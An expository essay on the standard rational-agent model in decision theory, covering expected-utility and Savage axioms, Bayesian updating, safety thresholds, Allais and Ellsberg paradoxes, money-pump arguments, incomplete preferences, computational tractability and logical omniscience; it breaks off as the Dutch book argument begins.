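# The rational agent of philosophy and economics, its limits, and reasoning about safe action

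## The standard model of a rational agent

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit, or should fit, with what the agent believes and wants. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act, usually a person but sometimes a family, a company or a state. Philosophers and economists have mostly used one model of an agent, called the standard model. In this model, the agent has complete and consistent preferences. Its degrees of belief, called credences, are numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability. It knows every logical consequence of what it knows. It chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its utility, a number for how much the agent wants that outcome.

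Critics of the standard model usually object that no person fits it and that nothing with finite time and memory could. How much that matters depends on what the model is for. Proving that an agent's action will not cause some harm requires assumptions about how the agent thinks and chooses, and a proof about an agent that never miscalculates may be worthless for one that does. The model still needs to be stated exactly, because most of its rivals keep some parts of it and reject others.

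### Preferences and utility

The theory starts from preference and gets to utility later. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B when it is indifferent between them. The options are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome, and the prizes in a lottery can be further lotteries. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put three conditions on such preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives in roughly this form:

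- Ordering: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (completeness), and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C (transitivity).
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then for any C and any p, the agent likes "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C".

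Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

where the x's are the prizes and the p's their probabilities.

Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. By continuity, the person finds some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. Every outcome between the worst and the best gets its utility in the same way. Independence then lets us replace each prize in any lottery with a gamble between the worst and best outcomes that the agent finds equally good. If the agent also treats a lottery over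 lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall chances, the result is equivalent to a single gamble between those two outcomes. Its chance of the best outcome is the original lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one.

The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam had scored 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would score 4 and the agent would make the same choices. A utility of −1000 therefore has meaning only relative to the utilities of other outcomes, and this relation reflects the gambles the agent would accept between them. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes writers who think utility is something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, from those who think it is a convenient summary of preferences. The disagreement matters in practice because, on the summary view, an agent whose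 preferences break the axioms, as many people's do, has no utilities to maximise.

### Acts, states and consequences

Unlike lotteries, most choices don't come with stated probabilities. Even a mountaineer with good weather statistics has to judge whether they apply today. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) models such choices. In this model, the world is whatever the person is concerned about. A state is a description of the world that omits nothing relevant, and an event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

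Savage's illustration is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, one saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, one saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

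Savage then put conditions on preferences among acts. The preferences cover every function from states to consequences, including absurd ones, such as an act that brings a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. They must form an ordering, as before. They must also satisfy the sure-thing principle, which serves the same purpose as independence. If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, those shared consequences do not affect which act the person prefers. Savage's example is a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the next election, would also buy it if the Democrat won, and so buys it.

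The remaining conditions are more technical. The value of a consequence must not depend on the state in which it arrives, and the size of a prize must not affect which event the person would rather stake it on. The person must care about something. Lastly, it must be possible to cut the states into events so improbable that attaching any consequence to one of them, however terrible, leaves a strict preference as it was. (Savage had a seventh postulate, but these six suffice for acts with finitely many consequences.)

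What Savage got in return was probability. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails evidently thinks heads more likely. With finely divisible events, comparisons like this fix a single probability function P, and the person ranks acts by

U(f) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) · u(f(s)).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken probabilities as given. Savage derived them from preferences, along with the utilities.

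The formula applies only when the choice of act does not alter the probabilities of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot treat "I live to 80" as a state, because smoking changes how likely it is. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids this problem by weighting each outcome by its probability given the act.

In Savage's scheme, a plan for every contingency counts as one decision, so a fully consistent person would choose a policy for the rest of life all at once. Savage himself called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought no one could plan even a picnic this way. He proposed applying the theory to small worlds, which are tables with few distinctions in them, but admitted that he had no general rule for picking them. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, under which a small table will do if the agent is justified in believing, without having done the full calculation,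 that the full table would give the same answer.

### Credences and how they change

The probabilities in Savage's sum are the agent's credences. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states the probability axioms for a credence function Cr:

1. For any proposition A, Cr(A) lies between 0 and 1.
2. If A is logically necessary, Cr(A) = 1.
3. If A and B are logically incompatible, Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B).

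Credences that obey these axioms are called coherent, as are preferences that satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The axioms for credences imply that the credence in not-A is 1 − Cr(A), that logically equivalent propositions get equal credence, and that a proposition never gets more credence than something it entails. The second of these axioms requires logical omniscience, which is certainty of every logical truth.

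For learning, the model needs conditional credence, the credence in A on the supposition that E is true:

Cr(A / E) = Cr(A and E) ÷ Cr(E), provided Cr(E) is above 0.

Conditionalisation is the rule that when an agent learns E and nothing more, its new credence in A should equal its old credence in A given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into steps. The agent first sets its credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero. It then scales up its credences in the remaining possibilities by a common factor until they sum to 1. Finally, it finds its credence in each proposition by adding up its new credences in the possibilities where that proposition is true.

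For example, an agent about to roll two dice gives each of the 36 possible results a credence of 1/36. Nine of those results have both dice below 4, so its credence that both will be below 4 is 1/4. If it then learns only that the first die is below 4, its credence in each of the 18 results this rules out falls to zero, and its credence in each of the other 18 doubles to 1/18. Nine of those 18 have both dice below 4, so its credence that both are below 4 rises to 1/2. The remaining results keep their proportions to one another because the evidence fits them all equally well. A possibility with zero credence stays at zero because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so an agent that has given a disaster no credence at all cannot come to expect it by conditionalising.

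### Economic man and the uses of the model

The axioms concern which options an agent prefers and which credences it holds, however it reached them. Earlier descriptions of economic man, the economists' name for their rational agent, included more about his thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the figure from John Stuart Mill, who in 1844 described a self-interested person out to maximise his own utility, through William Jevons's calculating consumer of 1871, to Frank Knight, who in 1921 added perfect foresight and clearly defined risks. Early in this history, utility was widely taken to be [a quantity in the mind, often pleasure]. Economists turned from how people reason to what they choose in the 1940s, when Paul Samuelson recast utility in terms of revealed preference, the preferences that people's choices display, and von Neumann and Morgenstern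 supplied their axioms.

Defining preference as choice had advantages. Choices are observable, and preferences defined this way are automatically complete, since the agent has to choose something. Savage also wanted to determine what a person prefers from their decisions rather than from introspection. But the theory of rational choice then no longer explained how an agent reaches a choice.

It also allowed confusion about the theory's purpose. A descriptive theory predicts or explains what people do. A normative theory supplies the standard for judging what they do. A prescriptive theory gives advice to agents with particular abilities. The same encyclopedia entry uses arithmetic as a comparison. Peano's axioms are the standard for correct sums, but they do not describe how children think when they add, and nobody teaches children to add by reciting them. A good curriculum depends on both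 the axioms and facts about children.

Savage considered his postulates crude as an empirical theory and wanted them mainly as a normative one, "to police my own decisions for consistency". Thoma adds that a good normative theory could be a bad guide to action if people who try to calculate expected utilities do worse than people who follow simple rules. Schwarz likewise notes in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts to choose but not the process for choosing them.

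A criticism can therefore apply to one reading of the model and not the others. Experiments in which people choose inconsistently count against the model as a description, but they don't refute it as a standard, much as a child's wrong sums don't refute arithmetic. Economists who follow Milton Friedman can also fall back on a weaker description, since they claim only that people behave as if they maximised expected utility. The objection that nobody could carry out the calculations applies to the model as advice. To challenge the standard, a critic has to argue that an agent could violate it and still be reasonable, or that a standard no real agent can meet does not bind any of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* sets out one reply, that real agents should come as close to the ideal as they can.

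### Safe action

A safe action avoids a specified bad outcome, and safety can be defined as a guarantee or as a probability threshold. An act f is guaranteed safe if f(s) is not the bad outcome in any state s that has not been ruled out. It is safe at level t if its probability of avoiding the bad outcome is at least t. If the bad outcome is losing the five good eggs, throwing the sixth egg away and using the saucer are both guaranteed safe. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is safe only at levels no higher than the probability that it is good.

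Both definitions depend on a model of the agent. A guarantee covers the possibilities left open, which for the standard agent are the states logically consistent with what it knows. An agent that has not worked out all the consequences of its knowledge may have more possibilities open, so a guarantee over the smaller set is of little use to it. The threshold needs a probability function, and if this is the agent's own credence function, coherence offers little protection. The axioms require only that credences fit together, so a perfectly coherent agent can still be hugely overconfident about the world.

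The standard agent has no special preference for safe acts. Continuity implies that it will risk any outcome, however bad, for a slight gain if the chance of that outcome is small enough. Many people balk at risking their life for $10, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill. Anyone who wants a guarantee of safety to override all other considerations must still either drop continuity or impose the guarantee as a constraint from outside the model.

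### An invented example: the valve

Suppose a technician has a complete and correct wiring diagram of a plant. She could deduce from the diagram whether opening a certain valve is harmless, but that would take an hour, and she has to act now. She can either open the valve or shut the plant down.

| Act | Opening is harmless | Opening is not harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 10 | −1000 |
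| Shut down | −5 | −5 |

The wiring is the same whatever she does, so Savage's formula applies as it stands. Say that from experience with similar plants she has credence 0.95 that opening is harmless. Then

EU(open) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1000) = 9.5 − 50 = −40.5

EU(shut down) = −5

and she should shut down. With credence c that opening is harmless, the two acts tie when 10c − 1000(1 − c) = −5, which gives c = 995/1010, or about 0.985. Above that she should open. This break-even point is also what the utilities mean on von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction: a shutdown is as good, to her, as a gamble with a 98.5% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Making the accident a thousand times worse, at −1,000,000, moves the break-even credence to about 0.999985. No finite number moves it to 1.

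A safety rule that sets a minimum credence can disagree with this calculation in either direction. At a credence of 0.95, a threshold of 0.9 permits opening, though opening has far lower expected utility than shutting down. At 0.987, opening has the higher expected utility, but a threshold of 0.99 forbids it.

An agent that knew all the consequences of the diagram would already be certain whether opening is harmless, and would open if it is and shut down if it is not. If opening is in fact harmless, then the ideal agent would open, and opening is guaranteed safe as long as the possibilities considered are those consistent with the diagram. But opening is still reckless for the technician, who has a 5% credence in disaster and no time to check, so it is bad advice to tell her to come as close as possible to the ideal agent's choice.

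Conditionalisation doesn't help either, because the hour's work would give her no new evidence, only a consequence of evidence she already has. If she is certain of the diagram, the probability axioms already require her credence to be 0 or 1. Savage similarly observed that his rational person cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematics. The calculation that sensibly favours shutting down uses the standard model's formula with a credence of 0.95, which the model does not allow.

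## What people choose and what rationality requires of preferences

The technician at the valve broke the standard model's rules for credences. Researchers can test the model's rules for preferences more directly, by offering people gambles and checking whether any utility function fits their choices. For some simple pairs of gambles, no utility function fits the choices people make.

### The Allais and Ellsberg problems

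In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which people tend to violate independence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a version of them to 72 people in *Prospect Theory* (1979). The prizes were hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds, when a typical Israeli family took home about 3,000 a month.

| Problem | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
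| 1 | B: 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| 2 | C: 33% chance of 2,500, 67% chance of nothing | 83% |
| 2 | D: 34% chance of 2,400, 66% chance of nothing | 17% |

Set the utility of nothing at 0. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers B to A must have

u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.66·u(2,400), and so 0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500).

Preferring C to D requires 0.33·u(2,500) > 0.34·u(2,400), the reverse of what preferring B to A requires. No utility function satisfies both inequalities, however cautious the person is about money. A and B share a 66% chance of 2,400, and Problem 2 replaces it with a 66% chance of nothing. Under independence, this change should make no difference to the choice. People seem to care more about the step from a 99% chance to certainty than about an equal step in the middle of the probability scale. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) reported that violations like these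 appear with real payoffs as well as hypothetical ones.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem concerns unknown probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather have $100 if the next ball is red than $100 if it is black. Many of the same people would rather have $100 if the ball is black or yellow than $100 if it is red or yellow. If they prefer whichever bet they think is more likely to pay, the first choice implies R > B, where R, B and Y are their credences in the three colours. The second implies B + Y > R + Y, and so B > R.

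Yellow pays the same under both bets in each pair, so these choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Savage's method also can't recover a credence in black from them. Applying a safety threshold requires a probability, which someone who chooses this way may not have.

### Disputed findings

Other well-known evidence against the model is weaker than it first looked. In 1969 Tversky showed people pairs of gambles, 20 times each, in which the gamble with the better chance of winning had the smaller prize. Some people usually picked the larger prize when the two gambles were similar but the better chance when they differed more, so their majority choices formed a cycle.

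A person's most frequent choices can form a cycle even if their ranking is transitive at every moment. Suppose a person ranks three options in the order X, Y, Z a third of the time, Y, Z, X a third of the time, and Z, X, Y a third of the time. Over many trials, the person picks X over Y two times in three, Y over Z two times in three, and Z over X two times in three. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that much of the evidence for intransitivity pools choices made at different times in this way, and that a mixture of changing but transitive rankings fits the data well. The standard model allows people to change their minds, but a model that gives a person one fixed ranking would still predict the choices badly.

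Researchers also dispute loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses weighed about 2.25 times as much as gains for their median subject. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart showed in 2015 that changing the range of gains and losses people saw during the experiment could eliminate or even reverse the effect. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that inertia explains many findings that others attribute to loss aversion. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with samples totalling more than 17,000 people, which did show loss aversion, though it was weaker among people who knew more about what they were choosing. None of this affects the Allais and Ellsberg problems, which involve no losses and no repeated trials.

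### Money pumps

Even if many people break the axioms, whether they are irrational to do so is a separate question. The usual argument that they are is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to defend every axiom this way and begins with a story about a dean who has three contracts on his desk. They are for a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). You prefer A to B and B to C because each step up in rank costs only a little salary, but you prefer C to A because the difference in pay is large. You start with A and pay the dean $20 to swap it for C, then $20 to swap C for B, then $20 to swap B for A. You end up with A again and $60 less.

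A little foresight defeats this version. If you know that you'll end up paying to return to A, you can stop at C. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. You hold A, and you know everything that is coming:

1. The dean offers to leave you alone for a small fee, so that you keep A but are slightly poorer.
2. If you refuse, he offers to swap A for B.
3. If you refuse that too, he offers to swap A for C, and then he stops.

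You can reason backwards from the last offer. There you would take C, since you prefer it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and you would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less the fee and B. You prefer A to B, so you pay the fee if it is small enough. Yet you could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

To get from here to the conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs several premises:

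- If you prefer A to B, you prefer it by some margin, so there is a fee small enough to be worth paying.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what you can still reach from there, and not on what you have already passed up. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- You predict your own later choices and take them into account, at least at points you can reach without having already chosen irrationally.
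- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- The situation is possible, and if preferences force you to act irrationally in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Because of the last premise, it doesn't matter that few deans behave like this. Gustafsson thinks a person's rationality should not depend on whom they happen to meet. He means the argument to expose a fault in the preferences, and he does not claim that anyone will lose money because of it.

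One response to an apparent violation of the axioms is to describe the outcomes more finely. For example, you might prefer A to B, but prefer B to paying for A when you could have had A for free. Gustafsson replies that if any difference in description can count as a difference in outcome, no pattern of choice could violate any axiom. He counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. The argument therefore depends on a prior view about what it is rational to care about, which the axioms do not supply.

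A similar pump works against the Allais choices. Take someone who chose B and C in Kahneman and Tversky's problems, and suppose that she would also take a certain 2,400 over a 33/34 chance of 2,500. She holds option C, which we can run in two stages: a 34% chance of reaching the second stage, and then a 33/34 chance of 2,500. She knows that if she reaches the second stage, someone will offer to swap her gamble for a certain 2,400, and that she will accept. From where she stands now, then, she effectively holds D, which she likes less than C. So she pays a small fee in advance to prevent the offer. She could have kept C for free by ignoring the offer when it came. (If she would instead prefer the 33/34 gamble, a matching pump exploits her choice of B over A.)

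Many people react to both examples by saying that she should make a plan and stick to it. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It conflicts with decision-tree separability, since a resolute agent turns down an offer because of an earlier plan and not because of the options that remain. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all. On the bluntest version, you follow the plan even though you now prefer not to, and it is hard to see how that is acting rationally on your preferences.

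### Incomplete preferences

Doubts about completeness go back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who called it "very dubious" as an idealisation, as *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) counts Savage and Robert Aumann among those who denied that rationality requires it. Any limited agent may also leave a comparison unresolved for ordinary reasons that the paper lists, such as lack of time or the amount of computation required.

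Having to choose between options does not make a person's preferences complete. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), illustrates this with a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). Someone may prefer neither to the other. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it (A+). If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap. She prefers A+ to A, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

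Suppose she holds A+. A trader offers her B for it, and she may accept, since she does not prefer A+. He then offers her A for B, and again she may accept. She now has the egg without the dollar. But her preferences did not require her to make these trades, and if she had stopped at the album, she would have made an ordinary exchange.

Gustafsson gets a forcing argument in two steps. First, he claims that making both trades would be irrational, since she would have given up a dollar for nothing, and he argues that if a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be. The second choice isn't, because by then A+ is gone and she has no preference between the remaining options, so the first must be. Second, whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what she will do later, so swapping A+ for B is irrational even if she would go on to keep the album. The resulting precautionary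 rule is not to give up something for a later choice that might leave you with a worse version of it and can't leave you with anything you prefer.

The rule protects her from that trader but exposes her to another. Let A− and B− be the egg and the album after she pays a dollar, and suppose small sums still don't settle the comparison between the egg and the album. She holds A+, and the trader makes up to four offers for it, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

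| Offer | If she accepts | What she predicts if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | A− or B |
| Second | A− | B |
| Third | B | A+ or B− |
| Fourth | B− | A+ |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. At the third, refusing could leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get her anything she prefers to B, so she accepts under the precaution rule. At the second, she might accept A− or wait for B. At the first, refusing could leave her with A−, which is worse than A, and could not get her anything she prefers to A. So she accepts A and loses the dollar, though she could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers.

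Thornley replies that the agent can avoid all such pumps with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. In the four-offer case, she will not accept A− after refusing A. If she also refuses B, she will not accept B−, so she keeps A+. At the first offer, she can see that refusing leads to A+ or B, neither of which is worse than A, so she refuses.

The policy never makes her act against a preference. If it did, she would reach a point where she prefers X to the only alternative, Y, but the policy rules out X because she earlier turned down something better, Z. If her strict preferences are transitive, she also prefers Z to Y. Both remaining options are then worse than Z, so an agent who can look ahead would have taken Z when she had the chance. The proof assumes that she knows which offers are coming and can predict her own choices, but so does the money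 pump argument.

Gustafsson replies by appealing to separability. Once the agent has turned A down, he sees no reason why A should affect what she may choose from the options still open. This is a good objection to an agent who would have to override a preference to stick to her plan, but it is much weaker here because this agent has no preference between A− and B. Something else has to settle her choice, and it is not obvious why remembering past offers is a worse way to settle it than tossing a coin.

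The policy does make her harder to predict. Two agents with the same preferences, facing the same options, may do different things because they refused different offers earlier. To prove that such an agent will avoid some outcome, we would need to know her history as well as her preferences.

Gustafsson relies on completeness in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the stronger forms of independence, so if the argument for completeness fails, these fail too. His arguments against cycles and for the weakest form of independence do not depend on completeness.

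Giving up completeness creates its own problems. A common way to model an agent with preferential gaps is to give her several utility functions and say that she prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. Suppose she cares about two goods, has no settled rate of exchange between them, and can have either 4 units of each for certain or a coin toss that decides which good she gets 10 units of, with none of the other. The toss brings 5 units of each on average, so she prefers it under every exchange rate. Yet she does not prefer either possible result of the toss to the sure thing, since each is worse under some exchange rates. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) rules out such preferences with the principle that nobody should prefer a gamble unless some result of it is better than some result of the alternative. The paper proves that this principle contradicts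 independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. It keeps the principle, gives up independence, and shows that the resulting theory is consistent.

### From avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility

Some writers on AI use the money pump argument to predict that advanced systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. They reason that developers will put great effort into making these systems competent, and that competent systems will not let others exploit them. The philosopher Adam Bales argues that the conclusion does not follow.

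One gap is continuity, for which even Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Suppose someone will not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, in exchange for a second candy bar. She will pay a penny to remove a risk of death, whether it is 1% or one in a trillion. She gets something for her penny and nobody has led her into a sure loss, though her choice may look fanatical. The threat of exploitation therefore gives an agent no reason to stop putting guaranteed safety above everything else.

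Bales also doubts that a competent agent would bother to make itself immune to money pumps. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles by the same arithmetic as the drifting rankings above, yet they survive in fierce competition. Real exploiters mostly use lies, threats or better information, which also work on an agent with fully coherent preferences. Full coherence also takes effort that the agent could put into something more useful, such as learning about financial markets. Gustafsson can accept all of this because he is asking what rationality requires, not what agents will be like. But how often an agent will meet a money pump matters a great deal for predicting its behaviour.

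Bales adds that even if the prediction were true, we would learn little from it. Suppose that an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. We can describe it as the victim of a money pump, or as an agent that values a banana highly at one time, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, in which case it is maximising expected utility. Unless we know independently what an agent wants, the claim that it maximises expected utility is compatible with anything it might do, including the harm we want to rule out. Bales still thinks the pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems some way towards the model, especially where exploitation is a real risk.

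### What a limited agent can compute

Gustafsson considers whether completeness demands too much of limited minds, and responds by comparing a person to a calculator. A calculator uses a small procedure to work out any sum on request, without storing them all, and a person could likewise have a procedure for comparing any two options. This is plausible for pairs, but an agent runs into difficulty when it has to find the best of very many options.

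Modibo Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021) studies an agent who faces many decisions at once, such as a shopper in a large store or an investor with dozens of assets. With 100 decisions and two options in each, a list of the options has only 200 entries, but the options combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, which is more than 10³⁰. Camara calls a way of choosing tractable if a computer program could carry it out on any such menu in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the list's length. This standard is generous, since it permits procedures far too slow for any person.

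Very few utility functions meet it. Suppose that the decisions are interchangeable, as they are for an investor who does not care which asset her income comes from. Camara proves that she can tractably maximise expected utility only if her utility function is a plain sum over the decisions:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

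The proof shows that an agent who could do better could also solve a hard problem. Given m clauses, each of the form "v₁ is true or v₂ is false", the problem is to choose truth values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. Nobody knows a fast general method, and none exists if P ≠ NP.

We can turn the puzzle into a set of gambles. The agent makes one decision for each variable, choosing between an option that stands for "true" and one that stands for "false". There are m equally likely states of the world, one for each clause, and an option pays 1 in every state whose clause it satisfies and 0 in the others. Suppose the agent's utility is the largest single payoff she receives, as it might be for someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. In each state her utility is 1 if at least one of her options satisfies that state's clause, so her expected utility is the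 number of satisfied clauses divided by m. Her best combination of options is therefore a solution to the puzzle. Camara shows that some construction of this kind exists for every symmetric utility function that is not a plain sum.

An agent whose utility is a sum can make each decision separately and still get the best total. Economists call deciding this way narrow choice bracketing, and people do it. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. In one, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Most people made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every case. In the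 experiments of *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), narrow bracketing best described between 68% and 78% of subjects, and only 6% to 13% considered all their decisions together.

An investor who cares only about her total income must be neutral about risk to keep her decisions tractable. If her utility depends only on the total and is also a sum of separate terms for each asset, it must be linear in the total. She therefore can't give extra weight to avoiding ruin. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020) gives the example of a risk-averse insurance company deciding which contracts to accept. Each contract may look acceptable on its own, but one severe wildfire season could bring claims on many of them at once.

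When decisions are not interchangeable, slightly more kinds of choice behaviour are both tractable and consistent with the axioms. Someone deciding where to live may value snow boots more in Chicago than in Los Angeles, and petrol more in Los Angeles than in Chicago. She can work out what she would buy in each city, one product at a time, and then choose the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing and proves, assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, that it covers everything that is both tractable and consistent with the axioms. It works only if few decisions interact. The decisions can be drawn as dots, with a line between any two whose values depend on each other. Deleting dots and merging neighbouring ones can produce a group in which every dot is joined to every other. The largest group that can be produced this way may grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of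 decisions.

An agent whose real goal is not tractable could follow the axioms with a simpler utility function that isn't her own, or she could drop the axioms and approximately maximize her own. Camara shows that for many goals the second option is far better in the worst case.

Suppose an agent values her total winnings at their square root and faces 98 decisions, with 100 equally likely states. In each decision she can choose a private gamble, which pays 1 in a single state that is different for each decision, or a common gamble, which pays 1 in the same two states every time. If she prefers more money and treats each decision separately, she always takes the common gamble, because it is twice as likely to pay. This gives her a 2% chance of winning 98, with an expected value of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2. Always taking the private gamble would give her a 98% chance of winning 1, with an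 expected value of 0.98. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 states, the expected value is about 0.02 if she always takes the common gamble and almost 1 if she always takes the private one.

Safety rules applied to one action at a time have the same weakness. If 98 actions each carry a 1% chance of disaster, each is safe at the 99% level, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1% if they all go wrong in the same circumstances, about 63% if they are independent, and 98% if no two can go wrong together.

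A simple procedure avoids the agent's mistake. She goes through the decisions in order and each time picks the option that adds most to her real goal, given what she has already picked and pretending that all later decisions will bring nothing. Here she takes the common gamble once and the private gamble 97 times, for an expected value of 0.99, the best possible. For a large class of goals, in which more is better but each addition is worth no more than the last, Camara proves that this greedy procedure always secures at least half of the best achievable value. For many of the same goals, no tractable procedure that obeys the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction, however small, once the number of decisions is large enough. (This proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.)

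The result applies to procedures that must handle every menu of this kind. It does not show that any particular menu is too hard for an agent, since a program can store the best answer to a single menu, and someone with few decisions to make can check every combination. It also does not show how often the hard menus occur.

Still, an agent can easily protect herself against the bad menus. Camara suggests that she run both the greedy procedure and one that obeys the axioms, then take whichever answer scores higher on her real goal. She then never does worse than she would by obeying the axioms, and she always gets at least half of what was possible. Her choices no longer maximise any single utility function, because the winning procedure varies from menu to menu. If Gustafsson is right, some possible series of trades would lead a person with such preferences to pay for what she could have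 kept. She could avoid this by always obeying the axioms, but on some menus she would then lose nearly everything she could have had.

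## Logical omniscience and the arguments for requiring it

The standard model's rules for credences also demand calculations that a limited agent cannot finish. Suppose A entails B. Then A and not-B are logically incompatible, so by the third probability axiom

Cr(A or not-B) = Cr(A) + Cr(not-B) = Cr(A) + 1 − Cr(B).

No credence exceeds 1, so Cr(A) cannot exceed Cr(B). An agent must be at least as confident in each consequence of a claim as in the claim itself, whether or not anyone has noticed that it is a consequence. If the agent is certain of A, it must also be certain of B.

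Weakening the second axiom, which requires certainty of every logical truth, would not avoid logical omniscience. Suppose the axiom covered only the simplest truths, those of the form "P or not-P". Cr(not-B) would still equal 1 − Cr(B), which is all the derivation needs. Every logical truth follows from "P or not-P", so every logical truth would still get credence 1. The third axiom causes the problem because it applies to any two propositions that are in fact incompatible, however hard that is to see.

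*Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (Savage, 1967) describes an awkward consequence of the theory for a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. Most people would give each possible value a credence of about 1/10, and so would pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is 7. The theory allows only a credence of 0 or 1, so the person would have to compute the digit to comply with it, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox.

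Ian Hacking (1988), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reply first published in 1967, distinguishes this case from a harder one. There is a known method for computing digits of π, but it takes too much work. In the harder case, the person deciding has no method for finding out whether a hypothesis follows from the evidence, either because nobody knows one or because she has no access to it. Telling her to compute the answer doesn't help her, however much work she is willing to do.

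The demand for logical omniscience looks too strong even where the calculation is short. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) describes a first-year student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and has to test Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is true in all four rows of its table. Where p is true, the formula is true because its last part is. Where p is false, p → q is true, so (p → q) → p is false, which makes the whole formula true. It would be odd to call the student irrational for being unsure of this before she starts, or for growing more confident with each row she completes.

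### The Dutch book and accuracy arguments

Two arguments support the axioms, and so seem to convict the student. The first, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together lose money whatever happens. It runs as follows:

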